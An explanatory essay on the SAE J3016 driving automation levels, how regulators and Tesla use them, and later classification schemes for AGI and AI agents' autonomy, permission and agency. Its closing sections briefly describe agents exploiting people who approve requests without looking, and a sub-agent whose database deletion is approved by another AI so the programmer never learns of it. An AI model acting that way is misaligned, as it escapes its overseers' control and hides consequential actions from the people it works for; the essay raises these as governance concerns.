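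The third edition, published in June 2018, kept the same six levels. Around that time, SAE made a more visible change to the chart it publishes for a general audience. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the new chart used blue and green to separate features that need human supervision from those that don't. A driver who remembers only the colours knows whether to keep watching the road, which matters more than knowing how Levels 1 and 2 differ.

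SAE wrote the fourth edition, published in April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in a working group with members from nine countries. According to SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*, the main changes concerned remote support and the distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

The second edition had already defined a remote driver, such as someone who stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key while it parks itself. That person has to release the button if a dog runs into the car's path. The 2021 edition distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. If a driverless taxi stops at a blocked street and someone in a control room steers it around the obstacle, that person is driving it. If they only advise it to take another route, and the taxi steers, brakes and monitors the road, they are giving remote assistance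 and the taxi is still driving itself. Without this distinction, people could argue that a taxi whose company employs remote staff isn't at Level 4. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, called the remote terms one of the more important changes.

The line between Levels 3 and 4 had become unclear because makers could build Level 3 cars that stop by themselves if the driver ignores a request to take over. That looks like Level 4, where the system provides its own fallback. The 2021 edition calls such a stop a "failure mitigation strategy". A sample of the ISO version, published by iTeh Standards, lists a diagram of a Level 3 system stopping in its lane after the person fails to respond. The system is still Level 3 because its design relies on that person, and the stop is an emergency measure in case they don't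 respond. A Level 4 system may also request that a person take over, but it must be able to bring the car to safety if nobody does.

The 2021 edition was still current in September 2026, when BSI, the British standards body, listed the ISO/SAE text as "Current, Under Review". A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, and ISO plans to issue it as a technical specification.

### Why J3016 displaced its rival and lasted

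Defined terms probably did the most to help SAE's levels last. The levels depend on terms such as "fallback" and "sustained", so SAE could clarify a term or add a new one without renumbering the levels. When companies began to support driverless cars from control rooms, SAE defined remote assistance and left Level 4 unchanged. NHTSA's Level 4 depended on the phrase "an entire trip". No definition of a trip would have separated a shuttle from a car that can go anywhere, so NHTSA would have had to split the level.

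SAE also started from a scheme that others already used, since one of its stated principles was to build on existing work and change only what was necessary. This made it easier for the carmakers' association to follow.

Free access is a weaker explanation for SAE's success in 2016, because NHTSA's statement was also free, but it may have helped J3016 spread since then. SAE offers the 2021 edition as a free download, while ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for ISO/SAE's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). SAE's joint work with ISO came almost five years after NHTSA's switch, so it cannot explain the switch, but it made a rival international standard less likely. Wendling said its message to the world was "we're harmonized on the fundamentals".

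Other standards can build on J3016 because its level numbers are stable, and each one that does makes renumbering harder. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which covers vehicles that coordinate with one another, uses J3016's description of the driving task. According to ISO's *Road vehicles*, an ISO project registered in January 2026 on judging the safety of automated driving systems after they go into service uses the 2021 definition of those systems. Wendling said the committee aims to keep J3016 as general as a constitution, while other SAE groups write the detailed definitions in their own fields.

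*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits J3016 with adapting as the field learned. It says the standard first gave engineers a common vocabulary and later focused more on the people involved. SAE is not a neutral judge of its own standard, but the additions on remote staff and on drivers who fail to respond fit this description.

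J3016 was also easier to revise because it imposes no requirements. SAE describes the levels as descriptive and technical rather than legal, so clarifying the definition of Level 3 does not by itself give any carmaker a new duty. Carmakers would have had more reason to dispute each change if the levels carried duties.

However, the NHTSA levels that J3016 replaced were easy to displace. NHTSA had called its guidance provisional, few systems had been graded under it, and the agency's new policy dropped the levels without defending them. This one case is not enough to determine which of J3016's features was decisive.

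Keeping the levels stable has also preserved their weaknesses. The scale still combines how driving is split between the human and the system with the conditions in which the system can operate, and manufacturers still assign levels to their own products. Some advertise "Level 2+", which is not a level in J3016.

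## Where the SAE driving levels fail in use

SAE calls the levels in J3016 technical rather than legal, but legislators, regulators and advertisers have adopted them. A level can now affect whether a company needs a permit, which crashes it must report and what a buyer expects a car to do. Much of the trouble with these uses comes from J3016's rule that a feature's level depends on what its maker intends.

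### Tesla's letters to California

In October 2020, Tesla began letting some employees and customers try City Streets, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". The feature drives through ordinary urban traffic while the driver supervises. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which oversees self-driving car tests in the state, asked Tesla about it. Tesla's answer mattered because companies that test autonomous vehicles in California have to report how often a person takes over, while makers of driver assistance do not.

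Tesla answered that City Streets was at Level 2. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a November 2020 letter in which Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and unmapped roads. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes a second letter, sent that December. In it, Tesla said it did not expect any change that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, so the final release would also be at Level 2. Tesla said it would release features at Level 3 or above separately, with whatever permits they needed.

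Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2021 that he was highly confident the car would drive itself more reliably than a person within the year. But Tesla staff spoke to the DMV in March, and the DMV's memo of the call recorded that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

Under J3016, the level of Tesla's City Streets feature depends on what Tesla really intended to build. SAE International writes that a feature designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. City Streets was therefore an unfinished Level 4 or 5 feature if Tesla was building a car that drives itself and using its customers as test drivers, but a nearly finished Level 2 feature if Tesla was building a driver aid. A road test could not settle the question because the car could behave identically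 at every junction in both cases.

The list of limitations supports Tesla's answer, because a car that cannot respond to a fire engine needs a driver who watches the road, which is how J3016 describes Level 2. Electrek saw no contradiction with Musk's promises, since Tesla could sell a Level 2 feature first and take over responsibility for the driving in a later version. That may well have been the plan, but the DMV could only learn it from Tesla, which had a reason to prefer the lower level.

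### Two levels for one model of car

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is still at Level 2 in 2026, so the driver is responsible at all times, even though some owners now do little of the driving themselves (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). Endsley worried about people in this position because she expected them to lose track of what automation is doing as it becomes more reliable.

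Regulators have had more success challenging the product's name than its level. They can compare a name with what the car does, but they can check a level only against the maker's account of its own design. The California DMV ruled that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when Tesla advertised them or at the time of the ruling (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licence, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). In Europe, Tesla now calls the package "Tesla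 Assisted Driving". Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) attributes that change to German objections.

In Texas, Tesla claims a higher level. The Miami Herald reported that Tesla was listed in the state's register of automated vehicle operators with 42 Model Y cars, in effect certifying them itself under a new law for vehicles at Level 4 and above. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by September 2026 Tesla had more than 200 taxis running without safety drivers in Texas and Florida, and had put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on the streets of Austin.

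A customer's Model Y is at Level 2, while a Model Y in Tesla's taxi fleet is at Level 4. There can be sound reasons for this, since Tesla chooses where its taxis run and customers can drive anywhere. But the incentives also differ, since in California the lower level spared Tesla from reporting, and in Texas the higher one lets it carry paying passengers without a driver.

### Laws that use the levels, and one that doesn't

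The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, takes its definitions of Levels 3, 4 and 5 from the April 2021 edition of J3016. A company needs state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, and each day of operating without it is a separate offence. To get authorisation, the company or the manufacturer must state in writing that each vehicle can obey traffic law, has a recording device, meets federal standards, can come to a stable stop if the driving system fails, and is registered and insured.

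The state must approve an application that meets these requirements. The authorisation is free and does not expire, according to the *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* from TxDMV, the state's motor vehicle department. The department can restrict or revoke the authorisation if a vehicle has caused or is likely to cause serious injury, but it must first give the company time to correct the problem. Texas therefore relies on the company's own statements when it grants authorisation and on the department's supervision afterwards.

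Because Texas law names one edition of J3016, SAE cannot change the law by accident when it next revises the standard, but engineers and Texas lawyers may then have different definitions of Level 4 until the legislature updates the law. The levels also do not settle who is liable. SAE says the roles it assigns are technical, so Texas had to write its own rules. When a system at Level 3 or above is switched on, Texas law treats it as the vehicle's operator, but the law specifies who receives a traffic ticket only for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5.

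NHTSA uses the levels to decide what companies must report. Since 2021, its standing order on crash reporting has covered Levels 2 to 5, with broader requirements for Levels 3 to 5. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. An order limited to Levels 3 to 5 would have missed crashes in cars that Tesla classes at Level 2. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the software is because it isn't adjusted for how far people drove with it. It may also depend on how promptly companies report, and The Texas Tribune notes that federal investigators are looking into late reports by Tesla.

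A low level does not protect a maker from investigation, because NHTSA's power to look for defects does not depend on the level. In 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into all versions of Full Self-Driving, both "Beta" and "Supervised", and used J3016's definition of the driving task to describe the system.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses its own legal test instead of the levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed it so that a feature can drive it autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If the government decides that a vehicle passes and authorises it, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the feature is on, and a company is responsible instead.

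The British test still considers the maker's intent, but it also requires capability, which the maker doesn't get to judge. City Streets as Tesla described it in 2020 would fail, because a driver has to monitor it. The Act also allows the government to reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, which would have dealt with the name. Officials face a harder decision, though, because they must judge whether a vehicle is safe enough before it gets any legal benefit. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability for harm by AI agents, uses the Act as its case study and proposes a taxonomy of autonomy for agents.

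### Level 2+

Companies also advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", usually for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel or that handle city junctions as well as motorways. J3016 has no such levels, and SAE International writes that levels are "never fractional", giving 2.5 and 4.7 as examples of what not to write. Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road, but a driver could take the plus sign to mean that they can watch it slightly less closely.

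The Next Web quotes Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, who called "L2+" meaningless. It is meaningless as a description of the driver's job, but buyers also reasonably want to know what the car can do, and "Level 2" doesn't specify that. One Level 2 car can only keep its lane on a motorway, while another can turn across oncoming traffic in a town. SAE recommends adding the operational design domain, which would make the difference clear. "Level 2, motorways only" is more informative than "Level 2+", but it also reveals the car's limits, which may be why advertisers like the plus sign. J3016 is voluntary, so SAE can disapprove of the label but cannot stop anyone from using it.

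### The handover at Level 3

At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals them to. If the car gives ten seconds' notice at 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres in the time that someone who was reading has to look up, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. J3016 requires "sufficient time" for an appropriate response but sets no minimum number of seconds. Under J3016, the person is also expected to notice some failures, such as a broken suspension, without any signal from the car.

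Human-factors researchers have used simple algebra to compare designs for what the car should do if the driver doesn't respond. In this comparison, *p* is the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* is the benefit if they do, *b* is the benefit if the car deals with the situation itself, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder, and *c* is the harm if nobody is in control.

- A car that switches its automation off when the time runs out has an expected value of *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*.
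- A car that keeps control until the driver has taken over has an expected value of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever the driver might fail to respond. The driver's skill, *a*, cancels out, so the result holds even for excellent drivers. A compromise is to let drivers refuse the request if they don't feel able to take over. If they refuse with probability *v*, and would otherwise not have responded, the compromise is better than the first design by *v*(*b* + *c*).

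The researchers concluded that Level 3, as SAE defined it in 2016, was a poor goal for engineers, and that a level was missing between 3 and 4, in which the car requests a takeover but can manage without one. The algebra assumes that drivers respond equally often under both designs. Drivers who know that the car can handle an emergency without them might ignore more requests, and if they handle emergencies much better than the car does, the harm from missed takeovers could outweigh the benefit of the car's backup. The algebra also assumes that the car can reach safety on its own, which some Level 3 systems can't always do.

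Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, sees no gap in the scale. He writes on his blog Safe Autonomy (2021) that a Level 3 car that can always bring itself to a safe stop is by definition capable of Level 4. SAE International agrees. A car that can stop safely only when there is a clear hard shoulder, and otherwise relies on the driver, is still at Level 3.

This is consistent, but it leaves Level 3 very broad. The level includes cars that can reach safety without the driver in most situations and cars that need the driver in every situation, and a buyer would want to know which kind they were getting. A Level 4 car isn't necessarily useful either. Koopman points out that a system could pull over every kilometre, wait for a person to drive it back up to speed, and still be at Level 4.

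Carmakers have still continued with Level 3. When Mercedes-Benz was about to bring its Drive Pilot system to America, The Autopian called Level 3 even more confusing and flawed than Level 2. In October 2026, Volkswagen had only just begun testing under a Level 3 permit in the Chinese city of Hefei, with deliveries planned for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

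### Reading the levels as a ranking

SAE International describes its levels, numbered 0 to 5, as "nominal, rather than ordinal", and says it is a mistake to assume that 5 is best, as most people do. In Stevens's classification, nominal numbers are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts. On this reading, Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 2, and it doesn't necessarily arrive later. SAE mentions airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades.

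SAE is right about quality and difficulty, but calling the levels "nominal" goes too far. From Level 0 to Level 4, the system takes over more of the driving at each step, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can do so. The levels are therefore ordered, and SAE itself refers to "a step-wise progression through the levels" in its account of how it adapted the German categories. Readers understandably treat a scale that runs from "no" to "full" automation as ordered.

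Social scientists who spent three years interviewing developers of self-driving cars argue that the SAE levels make ever greater autonomy look like the natural direction of progress, so developers concentrate on sensors and computing power and neglect roads, maps and communication between vehicles. They also object that "Level 4" covers both Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on dedicated track at Heathrow Airport, which have little in common. The four grades of automation used for railways cause less trouble because trains run in a closed environment. For cars, the researchers would drop the numbers and describe the conditions each system needs, including the roads, the infrastructure and the behaviour of other people on the street.

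Their second objection is stronger, and SAE partly concedes it by asking manufacturers to state the operational design domain. The first is harder to establish from interviews, because taxi companies would have wanted to do without drivers even if nobody had numbered the levels.

SAE usually defends the levels as descriptive, saying they impose no requirements. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* adds that J3016 is for people in the industry and only its chart is for the public. But SAE lists usefulness in "law, media, and public discourse" among the standard's guiding principles, so the standard fails by SAE's own criteria when the public misunderstands it.

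People often misunderstand the SAE levels. Auto Innovators (2022), the American carmakers' association, wrote to SAE in March of that year about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers between Level 2 and the levels above it. Even Consumer Reports, which advises car buyers, wrongly says that the only difference between Levels 4 and 5 is that a person cannot take control at Level 5. That rule would put Tesla's Cybercab at Level 5 because it has no steering wheel, but under SAE's definition it is at Level 4 if Tesla designed it to work only in certain places.

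Better wording may not be enough to fix this. In one set of surveys, researchers tested how well consumers understood SAE's six levels and a new set of categories written for consumers. The new categories had mixed benefits. With both schemes, people were best at telling the two extremes apart, and the researchers suggested reducing the choice to "driving" and "riding". Misunderstandings are most dangerous in the middle of the scale, because a driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may stop watching the road.

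### Categories for the person in the car

Koopman (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user*, defines four modes by what the person has to do. In "assistive" mode the person drives and the car helps. In "supervised" mode the car drives while the person watches and corrects it. In "automated" mode nobody needs to watch the road, though someone on board may still have other duties. In "autonomous" mode the car needs nobody. Koopman offers the modes as a complement to SAE's levels, which he would leave to engineers.

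Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* has an even plainer rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". It classifies trips, vehicles and features separately. It distinguishes trips on which a person may have to drive "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which they may have to drive to reach their destination. This is roughly the line between Level 3 and a Level 4 feature that covers only part of a journey. Someone who sleeps through a request to drive is in danger on the first kind of trip but only delayed on the second. The scheme also puts vehicles that people can't drive in a separate category, so the lack of a steering wheel isn't mistaken for a higher level of automation.

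## Ladders for general AI and for AI agents

The driving levels grade a single task that most people roughly understand, while a ladder for general AI has to grade a system on almost anything people do with their minds. In November 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an influential attempt in *Position*. They proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They modelled the levels on SAE's driving levels and wanted one scale on which people could place their rival definitions of AGI.

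### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compare a system's performance with people's. They separately classify the system as either general or narrow, meaning that it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People hired online for small tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
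| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help but exclude physical tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they put it at Level 1. A 2025 version of their paper renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional" but kept its threshold, so old and new classifications remain comparable.

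### Where a 2026 model belongs

The leading models of 2026 do some work better than human experts and fail at other tasks. Morris and colleagues expected this unevenness and recommended that developers publish each model's levels across different tasks. A model's overall level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most tasks". Morris and colleagues declined to set a percentage but thought it would be very high, though probably below 100%.

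Suppose testers agree on 100 tasks. A model reaches the 99th percentile on 60 of them, the 90th on another 20, and the 50th on another 10, and does no better than an unskilled person on the last 10. The model is at Level 4 if "most" means more than half of the tasks, Level 3 if it means at least 80%, Level 2 if it means at least 90%, and Level 1 if it means at least 95%.

A model's level also depends on which tasks the testers choose. If they add 50 tasks that the model does badly, it reaches the 99th percentile on only 60 of 150, or 40%. Even if "most" means more than half, the model falls from Level 4 to Level 3, though nobody has changed it. This could easily happen, because Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, with good reason, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. But a developer with a legal duty attached to Level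 4 would have a strong interest in which tasks the testers added.

Whether a system reaches "at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults" also depends on who counts as skilled. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose a thousand such adults include 50 professional writers, who all write better than the other 950. A system that writes better than exactly 900 of the thousand is at the 90th percentile and therefore "Expert". But it writes worse than all 50 professionals, so it wouldn't even be "Competent" if they were the comparison group.

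Morris and colleagues' rating of the image generator DALL-E 2 depends on which people it is compared with. They rated it "Expert" because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But their definition calls for a comparison with people who have the skill, and beating most of those would only put the system above the 50th percentile, which is too low for "Expert". They were aware of the general difficulty, having criticised an earlier definition of AGI, which one of them had helped to popularise, for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?"

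The people in the comparison can also improve. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those people may use tools, including AI. If accountants can use the latest AI assistants during the test, an older system could fall from the 90th percentile to the 50th without getting worse at accounting.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, praises Morris and colleagues for treating generality and autonomy explicitly. It also finds that they need to explain in more detail how percentiles correspond to levels, that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the tests, and that certification and the choice of tests remain tied to Google DeepMind. This last point would put the company in much the same position as a carmaker that assigns its own SAE level.

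Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing systems into narrow and general, because generality comes in degrees. Their scale has five steps above zero, from a system that can master one game to one that can do every cognitive task people can. It separates a Go program from a driverless car, both of which Morris and colleagues would call narrow. The scale doesn't make it easier to settle the task list, since someone still has to decide what counts as "the majority" of human task domains at the fourth step.

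### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a different ladder, which became public through Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
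5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

PYMNTS reported that OpenAI believed it was at Level 1 and approaching Level 2, which it described as the ability to solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. A Level 3 agent could spend several days acting for its user.

Fortune (2024) noted how much OpenAI's ladder differed from Google DeepMind's, which has no level for doing the work of an organisation. The chatbots of the time were at Level 1 on both ladders, but the requirements for Level 2 differed. A model that solved physics problems as well as someone with a doctorate and did most other things badly might have reached OpenAI's Level 2, but it would have stayed at DeepMind's Level 1.

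OpenAI's stages combine several kinds of progress. Reasoning is a capability, while working alone for several days is a form of autonomy. Doing the work of an organisation might require many models working together, along with authority to sign contracts and spend money. A system need not reach the stages in order. A model can help a scientist with an invention (Level 4) by answering one question at a time, even if it could never carry out tasks unattended for several days (Level 3).

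A 2026 model may therefore fit the description of a late stage while failing parts of an earlier one. It can solve doctoral-level problems in one field and get easier ones wrong in another, and OpenAI's published descriptions don't specify how many fields a "Reasoner" has to cover or where AGI begins. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the term "AGI" had become sloppy and that some people would apply it to each of the five levels. The stages give employees and investors a rough idea of what the company hopes to build next. They would be a poor basis for legal duties, but OpenAI didn't propose them for that purpose.

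### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposed a profile of scores instead of a ladder. It scored AI systems on ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, hearing and the storage of long-term memories, with up to ten points for each. It defined AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across these abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

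The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so a company can see that it would be better suited to mathematical tasks than to work that depends on long-term memory. The total hides this difference and gives every ability equal weight, so a system that forgot everything it had learned as soon as a conversation ended could still score 90%.

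The mathematics scale is also saturated. GPT-5 gets full marks, and because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, a later model that did original mathematical research would score no higher.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Morris and colleagues' levels, proposes its own taxonomy of cognitive abilities. It argues that earlier measures, including Hendrycks and colleagues', don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Unless researchers give the same tests to a large sample of adults, a score of 57% shows what share of a checklist a model completed, but not how many people it would beat.

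### How much the user has to do

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy in a separate table, by the role the AI plays. The AI is a tool at Level 1, a consultant at Level 2, a collaborator at Level 3, an expert that leads the work at Level 4 and a fully autonomous agent at Level 5. They think greater capability "unlocks" higher levels, but people can still choose lower ones. A driving examiner, for example, would still want candidates to drive without automation. They listed fully autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", and expected Level 5 autonomy to require general AI at the 99th percentile or above.

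That seems too demanding for simple jobs. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a system that sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but left that step out as the sorting became more accurate. The system now involves an expert only when its confidence is low. It sends the other emails unattended, although it is clearly not general AI.

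Feng and colleagues start from the user's role instead of the AI's:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and the decisions, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
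| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 can be as small as how the agent phrases a question. Before writing a report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it. A Level 4 agent would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can have a low autonomy level. This is sometimes an advantage. For example, someone learning a language gets more practice from an agent that leaves part of the translation to them.

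They use the same distinction to criticise companies' safety frameworks that are based on whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself. Suppose one agent can earn money unaided, while another needs a person to click "approve" once. A test of unaided success would flag only the first, but anyone willing to click could get the same result from the second.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, could issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing one.

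The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent or its environment. A new tool for editing databases, for example, could create situations in which the agent should ask for approval. Renewal would catch changes that a one-time classification misses, but it could require a lot of testing if developers update the agent every few weeks. Feng and colleagues propose a faster procedure for minor updates.

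One proposed test determines an agent's level by how much help it needs to pass a set of tasks. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a helper answers requests for approval in the next round, gives advice in the one after, and does more each time until the agent passes.

This test measures design and capability together. Design matters because an agent that has to stop for approval fails the first round, since nobody answers. But a developer can also raise the agent's level by installing a better model, and an examiner can raise it by lowering the pass mark, without any change in when the agent asks for help. A poorly made agent that never asks for help or approval could fail every round and get a low level or none, even though its developer designed it to run unattended and its customers would probably need a warning more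 than anyone.

### Capability, permission and reach

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil deal with this in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) by giving each system one grade for capability and another for permission. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job but still need approval before they start. The capability grades run from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. The permission grades run from A1 to A5. At A3, an agent carries out several steps under supervision, and either a person approves its actions or there is a way to undo them or limit the damage. At A4, people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps.

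Reviewers grade capability first, which sets the highest permission they can consider. They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. One of ExxonMobil's systems finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and starts a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability C4 but run it at permission level A3, because an unchecked repair job could corrupt other data. If the company comes to trust the system, it can raise the permission without regrading its capability, and lower the permission later if something goes wrong.

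Zheng and colleagues wanted levels that would stay valid as models improve, so they avoided tying the levels to particular models or benchmarks. Separate grades should help, since a new model directly changes only one of them. The evidence so far is limited to two systems, both rated inside the company that built them. Zheng and colleagues leave for later work the question of how consistently different teams assign the levels.

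Their limit on permitted autonomy also fits some simple machines badly. A pattern-recognition model is at C1, so, read strictly, the limit allows it to work only when a person calls it. A camera that checks bottles for cracks all night would break this rule, however safe it was. Feng and colleagues could call the same camera both limited in capability and highly autonomous.

Safin and Balta adopt Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and add five levels of "agency", meaning what an agent can read and change. At the first level, the agent has only the text its user supplies. The second level adds safe local tools, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth, the agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at the fifth it can make ones that are hard to undo, such as payments or final legal filings.

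Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as separate choices. Safin and Balta agree that the two differ, but argue that designers can't safely choose one without considering the other. People catch fewer mistakes when an agent works alone, so it should usually have less power to do damage. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries can reasonably run unsupervised overnight, but one that files contracts probably shouldn't.

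The two 2026 schemes also treat the ability to undo an action differently. Zheng and colleagues use it to help determine how much permission an agent gets, while Safin and Balta consider it a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. If a developer makes an agent save its payments as drafts, both would regard the agent as safer, but Safin and Balta would lower its agency grade, while Zheng and colleagues might raise its permission grade.

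### Classifying a coding agent

Imagine that a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. The agent makes a plan and starts three sub-agents. One looks for the cause, another writes the fix and the third tests it. They can all read and edit files freely, but the lead agent has to ask the programmer before it installs software or puts the fix on the live site. The schemes would probably classify it like this:

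| Scheme | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues (autonomy) | 4 | The AI leads and the programmer gives guidance |
| OpenAI's stages | 3, if it can work for several days | It takes actions for its user |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | The programmer only approves certain commands |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy) | 3 | It does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions |
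| Zheng and colleagues | Capability C4, permission A3 | It can pursue an open-ended goal, but a person approves risky steps |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 4 when it asks and 5 when it doesn't, agency 5 | A bad change to the live site could cost a lot to undo |

Some of these differences are only a matter of numbering. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 and Zheng and colleagues' A3 both describe an agent that needs a person's approval for important actions. A contract that required "an agent at Level 3 or below" would allow such an agent under Zheng and colleagues' permission grades but forbid it under Feng and colleagues' levels.

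The sub-agents cause a deeper disagreement. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes a request, which can be another AI, so the lead agent is the sub-agents' user. If the testing sub-agent asks to delete a database and the lead agent agrees, the sub-agent is at Level 4 with another AI as its approver, and the programmer may never learn of the deletion. Safin and Balta address delegation more directly, saying that it increases the whole system's autonomy when a sub-agent replaces work that a person did. They also warn that delegation makes mistakes harder to trace.

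Zheng and colleagues insist on grading a multi-agent system as a whole. In their data-repair system, each sub-agent was only at C3, but together they could break a broad goal into steps and carry them out, which is C4. A company that certified each sub-agent separately would have missed the system's C4 capability.

People may not even agree on how many agents there are. *Defining AI Agents* finds no standard definition and contrasts OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents by their ability to complete tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic requires that the language model direct its own process and use of tools. If the testing sub-agent follows a fixed script, it might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

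All the approval-based grades assume that the programmer reads the requests. That assumption is no safer here than in content moderation. Feng and colleagues worry that agents with harmful aims could exploit people who approve everything without looking. *Defining AI Agents* cites a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

### When the user changes a setting

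Halfway through the job, the programmer gets tired of the approval requests and selects "don't ask again". The agent's capability stays the same, but according to Safin and Balta, removing an approval step moves the agent towards Level 5 at that step.

The agent doesn't clearly fit any level in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Their Level 5 gives the user no control except an off-switch, but this programmer can still send instructions or turn the requests back on. Safin and Balta adapted Feng and colleagues' levels and kept the names, but their Level 5 lets a supervisor intervene. The agent could therefore be at Level 5 under Safin and Balta's definition of "observer" and between Levels 4 and 5 under Feng and colleagues' definition.

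Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the agent may still be within A3 when it installs software without asking, if the company can easily remove the software. If it puts a fix on the live site without asking, and the effects are hard to reverse, it is acting at A4. The shop's managers may have authorised only A3, in which case the programmer has made a decision that belonged to them.
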